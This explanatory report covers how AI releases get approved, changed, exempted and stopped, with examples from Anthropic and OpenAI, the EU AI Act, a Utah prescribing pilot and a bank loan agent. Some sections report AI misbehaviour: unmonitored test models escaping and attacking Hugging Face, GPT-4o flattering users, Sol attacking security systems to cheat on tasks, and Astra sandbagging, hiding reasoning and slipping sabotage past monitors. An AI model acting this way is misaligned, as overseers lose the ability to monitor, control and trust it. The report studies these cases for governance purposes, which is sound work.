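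Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, must then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any plans to deploy or develop models that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.

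Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy process and also helps to approve its result. Each risk report covers all of the company's publicly available models, so it is not a record of a single release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. At least 200 employees see each final report without redactions, which gives more people the chance to object to a weak argument.

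Both companies give the chief executive a central role in the decision. This is defensible because few other people can hold back a launch that the whole company is waiting for, and a chief executive who signs can't blame a subordinate later. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Neither company ordinarily needs anyone outside its management to agree to a release.

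### The EU declaration of conformity

The EU's AI Act will require a signed declaration of conformity for every high-risk system, including the loan agent from December 2027. Under Article 47, the provider draws up the declaration, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements, and keeps it available to national authorities for ten years. Under Annex V, its contents include a reference that identifies the system, a statement that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration, and the name and function of the person who signed it.

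The declaration gives an inspector the name of the person who declared that the system complies with the law, but it may not explain why the residual risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires that risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who at the provider makes the judgement. A compliance manager could sign the loan agent's declaration without having seen the former loan officer's dissent.

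If the bank buys the agent from a supplier and uses it unchanged under the supplier's name, the supplier signs instead. That signature covers the purpose the supplier intended, but the supplier doesn't know how many loan officers the bank has kept or how many of the bank's customers are seasonal workers, so the bank still needs its own approval record.

### How the laboratories' decision rules scored

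Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%.

Rules for deciding whether to proceed scored much higher. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for these, and six, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 75%. The policies were weaker on the people involved in the decision. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group but 0% for an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer but 10% for an advisory committee, so each could improve by copying the other.

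A decision rule can score highly without restricting anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. An outsider may therefore know who will sign a release but not what level of risk would require that person to refuse.

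The grades measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and scoring involves judgement. The grades also predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

Even with better policies, each company would still judge its own risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) points out that no mechanism exists to validate developers' decisions about which risks are acceptable. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise such a decision but can't overturn it.

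### Whether internal use counts as a release

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An approval process that starts only when customers get access would have come too late to prevent the attack.

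Internal use should count as a release once a system does real work or can reach anything outside its test environment. An engineer would therefore need release approval to let the loan agent read live customer records, even if it sends no letters, but not to try it on old files in a sealed copy of the bank's system.

The laboratories' rules have been moving towards controls on internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced what AI could do. Its 2026 governance framework applies to internal use only in some cases, and only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. During its work on Astra, OpenAI added a test of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) that can block a model from internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment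 as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

OpenAI has also proposed an earlier checkpoint. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

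Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports if the model could pose a significantly greater risk of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such a risk, and must examine in its next report whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. Outsiders can learn from the decision this way, but the model may already have been in use for weeks.

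Small companies can't review every experiment. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) lets medical AI developers go ahead with feasibility studies and internal management tools without extra scrutiny if these don't directly affect patients. This is sensible for a feasibility study but riskier for a tool that plans nurses' shifts, which could be exempt because only staff use it, even though a bad plan can leave a ward short of nurses.

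### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update had gone well, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so the testers' unease was the clearest warning it had. The company weighed this warning against the good results and released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

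The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. People often like flattery, so asking users which version they prefer can favour the more flattering one. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training. The training and the trial therefore shared a weakness that the testers' assessments did not have.

OpenAI promised to start explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try updates early.

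When a release makes someone uneasy, the approver can delay it for a day or two, ask the testers which conversations bothered them, and try a few hundred similar ones. This is less disruptive than blocking every such release, which would leave very few approved. For GPT-4o, these tests would probably have traced the testers' vague unease to a measurable fault before millions of people used the update.

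### Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI had far more warning about Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

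The company supported this with comparisons to its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra was safer than Sol in these tests, but a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail.

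OpenAI in effect approved the release with conditions. Ordinary users got Astra without its most advanced cyber functions. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident the model helped defenders without too much potential for misuse. The company also added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

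On the day of the release, OpenAI also disclosed in its safety overview that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI's case for release relied partly on such monitors, so the finding weakened that part of the case. The company noted, however, that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

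This is a fuller account of residual risk than most companies publish. But neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview names the person who accepted that risk or gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Readers of the two documents can't tell whether the group was unanimous, divided or overruled.

OpenAI's framework also doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, as the forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI could publish the group's recommendation and a summary of any dissent without helping an attacker.

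### Utah's AI prescriber

An approver can also release a system in stages. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After patient 500, a physician checks a weekly sample.

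If all 100 prescriptions in the first stage are free of errors, the state can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 3%. A system that made a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without an error. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000.

Both stages could easily miss rare, serious mistakes. If the system overlooked a dangerous allergy in one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. The weekly sample would add evidence slowly. If 1% of prescriptions contained a mistake, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including one.

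The evidence also depends on how the physicians check. Seeing the system's choice first could prime them, like the nurses in the double-checking studies. And if they read only the answers the system collected, they can't notice a question it failed to ask.

For acne creams, 500 patients may still be enough. The short list of treatments limits how much harm a mistake can do, and patients who can't easily see a doctor get treatment sooner. The same 500 cases would be weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe insulin. It would also help to make each stage depend on results as well as the number of patients, so that a serious error at patient 480 restarts the count instead of leaving the system 20 patients from looser supervision.

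### The evidence that approval doesn't help

The main evidence against formal approval comes from DORA, a research programme (now part of Google) that surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed about 23,000 responses collected over four years from more than 2,000 organisations. Respondents described how their teams approved changes, how fast and how often they released them, how long repairs took, and what share of changes failed.

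Teams that needed outside approval, for example from a manager or a change board, released software more slowly and less often, and took longer to repair failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. The book concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process at all. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance.

DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 respondents, had similar results. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and DORA again found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

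DORA's explanation is plausible. A board that doesn't know a system well can't predict what a large change will do to it. Waiting for the board also encourages teams to bundle small changes into a big release, which is harder to check and repair. DORA recommends having a colleague on the team review each change, with automated tests to catch bad ones.

These are surveys rather than experiments, so they can't show that approval caused the poor performance. An organisation with fragile systems may have added a change board because its releases kept failing. Most respondents worked on routine software, where a failed change usually means an outage or a quick repair. The loan agent could wrongly refuse 600 people a year without causing a failure by DORA's definition. The surveys also didn't compare a distant board with a named approver who has independent test results and a written dissent.

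The findings are still evidence against slow approval. If the engineers have a fix for the weekly-pay fault in the live agent but the approver takes three weeks to sign, about 35 more people will be wrongly refused in the meantime, at a rate of 600 a year. The bank can avoid much of this delay by reserving the named approver for first releases and changes that could affect who gets a loan, and letting a second engineer approve other changes, such as a new font in the refusal letters.

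## Changes, exceptions and withdrawal after approval

Helen Marsh, the bank's chief risk officer, approved version 14 of the loan agent for 12 months, but the approval could be out of date within weeks. The supplier of the agent's language model may replace the model. The bank's engineers edit the prompts and connect new tools. Brokers might start submitting a third of the applications, so the agent would see more documents from people who have learned what gets a loan accepted. Staff also find other uses for a working system, so a branch manager might use the agent's income figures to choose whom to offer a credit card, although nobody has tested the agent for that purpose.

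The signed hash guards only against unapproved edits to the bank's own code, prompts and settings. A model that runs on the supplier's computers is not in the signed package, so it can change while the hash stays the same.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured how much such a change can matter in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, which is about chance. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over those three months. Both models are long obsolete, but customers still can't assume that a newer version will be better at their own task.

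### Sorting changes

The bank can reserve full approval for the changes that need it by having a validator, rather than the author of the change, ask two questions.

The validator first asks whether the change affects the agent's purpose, the people it decides about, its powers, or a safeguard that the approver relied on. If so, the change needs a new approval. If not, the validator asks whether it could alter any applicant's decision. If it could, validators repeat a set of tests chosen in advance, and the approver signs off on the new version based only on the results. Any other change needs only the usual check by a second engineer. When the validator can't tell, the change goes through the stricter process.

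| Change to the loan agent | Affects purpose, people, powers or safeguards? | Could alter a decision? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the refusal letter | No | No | No further review |
| Moving to the supplier's new model | No | Yes | Repeat the set tests |
| Letting the agent set interest rates | Yes | Yes | New approval |

The review a wording fix needs depends on where the words are. The same correction in the agent's instructions could change how it reads a payslip, so it would go to the set tests. Deleting the paragraph of the letter that explains how to appeal would remove a safeguard, so it would need a new approval. The build system can compare each version with the approved one and flag any difference outside the letter's spelling and layout.

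Validators can save work by running the new model on the 3,500 files that version 14 handled without a wrong refusal. Only a file that version 14 accepted and the new version refuses can be a new wrong refusal. If there are 40 such files, loan officers have to decide only those instead of about 1,400. The validators should replace some of the files each time, and the abuse testers should try new attacks as well as the old ones. If six of 50 forged payslips now get through instead of two, the risk is higher than the one Marsh accepted, and the change needs a new approval.

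Marsh's approval excluded setting interest rates, and the existing tests would provide almost no evidence about that use. Charging 9% instead of 8% on a five-year loan of $15,000 costs the borrower about $430. If the agent made this mistake with one in 100 of 120,000 borrowers, those 1,200 people would pay about $520,000 too much in total. That is nearly as much as the harm from 200 wrong refusals, the bank's annual limit, but a test that counts only wrong refusals would detect none of these errors.

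Small changes can also add up. If the bank accepts ten updates in a row because each makes at most 10% more errors than the version before it, the tenth could make about 2.6 times as many errors as the original version. Validators should therefore compare each update with the last version that received full approval.

### Change plans approved in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews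 the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release the planned changes without applying again.

For example, the maker of a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans might want to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. The plan could require the retrained program to find at least 95% of the tumours that specialists found in scans from each new brand, and to do no worse on scans from the old ones. The impact assessment would cover the effects of adding each brand separately and both together.

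The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends that acceptance criteria be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. A plan should include a way to stop the maker from releasing a change that fails them, and the maker should monitor the changes cumulatively. Revising the plan will usually need new authorisation, because otherwise the maker could later add any change to it.

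Every change has to stay within the device's original intended use, so the tumour program's maker couldn't use the plan to start recommending treatments. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, an FDA official has also suggested that moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter use may go beyond what a plan can cover.

In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA treats failure to follow the change plan, which could include missing the performance criteria, as a deviation. A deviation would generally put the device in breach of the law, and the agency may seize it or go to court. Many devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the comparison has to use the version from before any changes under the plan, which limits gradual drift.

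Under the plan, the regulator does its work earlier, before anyone can examine the changed device. The maker, which wants the change, then decides whether it fits the plan, runs the tests and judges the results. IMDRF expects patients to get improvements sooner, but gives no data on whether devices with plans are safer. The bank could write a similar plan for supplier updates to the loan agent and have its validators, who gain nothing from the updates, run the tests.

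### Triggers in EU law and at OpenAI

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Giving the agent power to set interest rates would qualify unless the bank had planned for it from the start, but correcting a letter would not. The new supplier model is the hard case, because the bank must run the tests before it knows whether the model affects the agent's accuracy enough to put compliance in doubt.

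Planned changes do not need reassessment under either the American or the European rules. But the FDA must authorise a device maker's plan, whereas a bank that builds its own credit system assesses itself, so no outsider would check whether its list of planned changes was too broad. A bank that buys an agent and substantially modifies it becomes the provider under the EU AI Act and takes on the provider's duties.

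A model report records a model's risk assessment under the EU's code of practice. Under its governance framework, OpenAI updates this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

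Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It skips the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The capabilities exemption has a gap, because an unchanged model becomes more dangerous when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. The other triggers should cover that if OpenAI notices, but a scheduled check is most useful for problems that nobody has noticed. The exemption for an upcoming release avoids duplicate work, but the framework doesn't say what happens to the old report if the release is delayed.

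### Using a system before validation is complete

The Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may not allow this. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation and doesn't specify who may allow the exception. It also excludes generative AI, though its approach would work for the loan agent.

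Suppose the supplier finds a security flaw and will switch off the agent's old model in ten days, but the validators need four weeks to test the new one. Marsh could allow the new model for 30 days on condition that a loan officer decides every application the agent would refuse. That is about 320 applications a day, within the 400 that the bank's 50 officers can decide. This condition directly prevents the harm the bank worries about most, but it doesn't prevent fraud, so the bank should also recheck more of the applications the agent accepts.

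The exception should expire automatically, because one that lasts until somebody cancels it can stay in force after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. If Marsh's signature on the new version expires after 30 days, the servers will stop running that version unless she signs again. Anyone who wants to continue will then have to explain why the tests are late.

### Federal waivers

Under memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a US federal agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and must recertify each waiver every year.

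OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each active waiver by 3 April 2026. If an agency withholds a use from its public inventory, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. It can't withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment.

Waivers seem to be rare, although there appears to be no published total for the whole government. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and identified one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed the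 tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Agencies can avoid the rules more easily by changing how they classify a tool. The Department of Energy reclassified two other tools as not high-impact. In July 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the agency gave no reason and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool and also gave no reason. Some of these changes may be honest corrections, but none would appear in a count of waivers.

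The US government's personnel office offers agencies model wording for a waiver request in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). In the request, the agency states why it can't follow the practice it wants waived, which other controls remain, and how long the waiver will last. The agency must also reassess the waiver after any material change and at least once a year. Under this wording, nobody is named as responsible for removing the need for the waiver, so an agency could renew it every year without fixing anything.

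The bank can avoid this by giving each exception an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and by reporting the number of open exceptions to its board. The count should include downgrades and extended pilots, and the report should show how often each one has been renewed. If exceptions cover three of the bank's 40 high-risk systems in January and 12 in June, the board should find out whether the rule is too strict or people are avoiding it.

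### Stopping the agent

Marsh's approval ends early if weekly rechecks find four wrong refusals in a month. The approval record doesn't specify how many refusals the analyst must recheck, so this condition may be less strict than it sounds.

If an update brought back the weekly-pay fault, the agent would wrongly refuse about 600 people a year, or one in 133 of its roughly 80,000 refusals. An analyst who rechecks 40 refusals a week would have about a 4% chance of finding four wrong ones in any month. Rechecking 250 a week would raise that chance to 96% but would take about six people working full time. Keeping the 40 and stopping at two wrong refusals would take less work than that and would catch the fault in 37% of months. An agent with half the permitted number of errors would set off that alarm in only about 2% of months.

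Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen, such as sending one applicant's financial information to another. Losing something the approval depended on should also stop it. The bank promised to keep 50 loan officers, and if 15 of them resign, the agent becomes riskier even though its software has not changed. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk may no longer hold, though its framework does not make them automatic grounds for withdrawal.

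The analyst who finds the problem should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so even a short delay to find a manager would have been expensive. Restarting the agent should require Marsh's signature, because the people who want it running again are often the ones who underestimated the fault. The bank also shouldn't punish someone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because the next person will then wait for more proof.

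Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A hospital that switches off a dosing tool mid-shift needs a pharmacist ready to calculate doses by hand. The bank could turn off only the agent's ability to refuse applications, so that it still accepts clear cases and loan officers decide the rest.

A written duty to stop using a non-compliant system is weak if nobody enforces it. OMB told agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact AI use that did not meet the minimum practices by 3 April 2026. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued the uses that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security published most of its entries on safeguards in July, and a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with those tools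 since April.

### When the supplier controls the model

A bank can restore its own code and prompts with a rehearsed rollback, but only the supplier can restore an old model. OpenAI could start withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days because it still had the previous version. If a supplier has retired the old model, its customers cannot go back to it.

Suppliers often sell access to dated versions that they promise not to change, then retire them. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and the bank's tests take eight weeks, the bank has four days left to fix any problems. A contract can require longer notice, early access to the new version and a period when both versions are available, though a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

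The bank can also check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 files every morning. If an update alters one decision in 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. If it alters one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. The agent's decisions may vary from run to run even without an update, so the bank first has to measure how many normally change overnight.

Vendors rarely let customers inspect a model. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a vendor's product and monitor its results even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. When a federal agency lacks access, OMB suggests either querying the system and observing its answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The bank should prefer the first method for the loan agent, because a vendor that has the test data can tune the model to it.

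Singapore's new guidelines also make financial institutions, as customers, accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This accountability gives a bank a reason to refuse a supplier whose terms are too loose, but no control over the model.

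A bank can run a model with published weights on its own computers and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. That model may read payslips less accurately than the best ones the bank could rent, and it won't get better at resisting new attacks until the bank replaces it. A second supplier is a fallback only if the bank has tested the agent with that supplier's model and repeats the tests when either model changes.

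Neither arrangement protects an applicant if most lenders rent the same model. A single update could make all their agents misread the same employer's payslips at once, so someone wrongly refused by one lender would be wrongly refused by the next. Each lender would see only a few extra refusals, so a regulator that collected results from all of them could spot the fault more easily.
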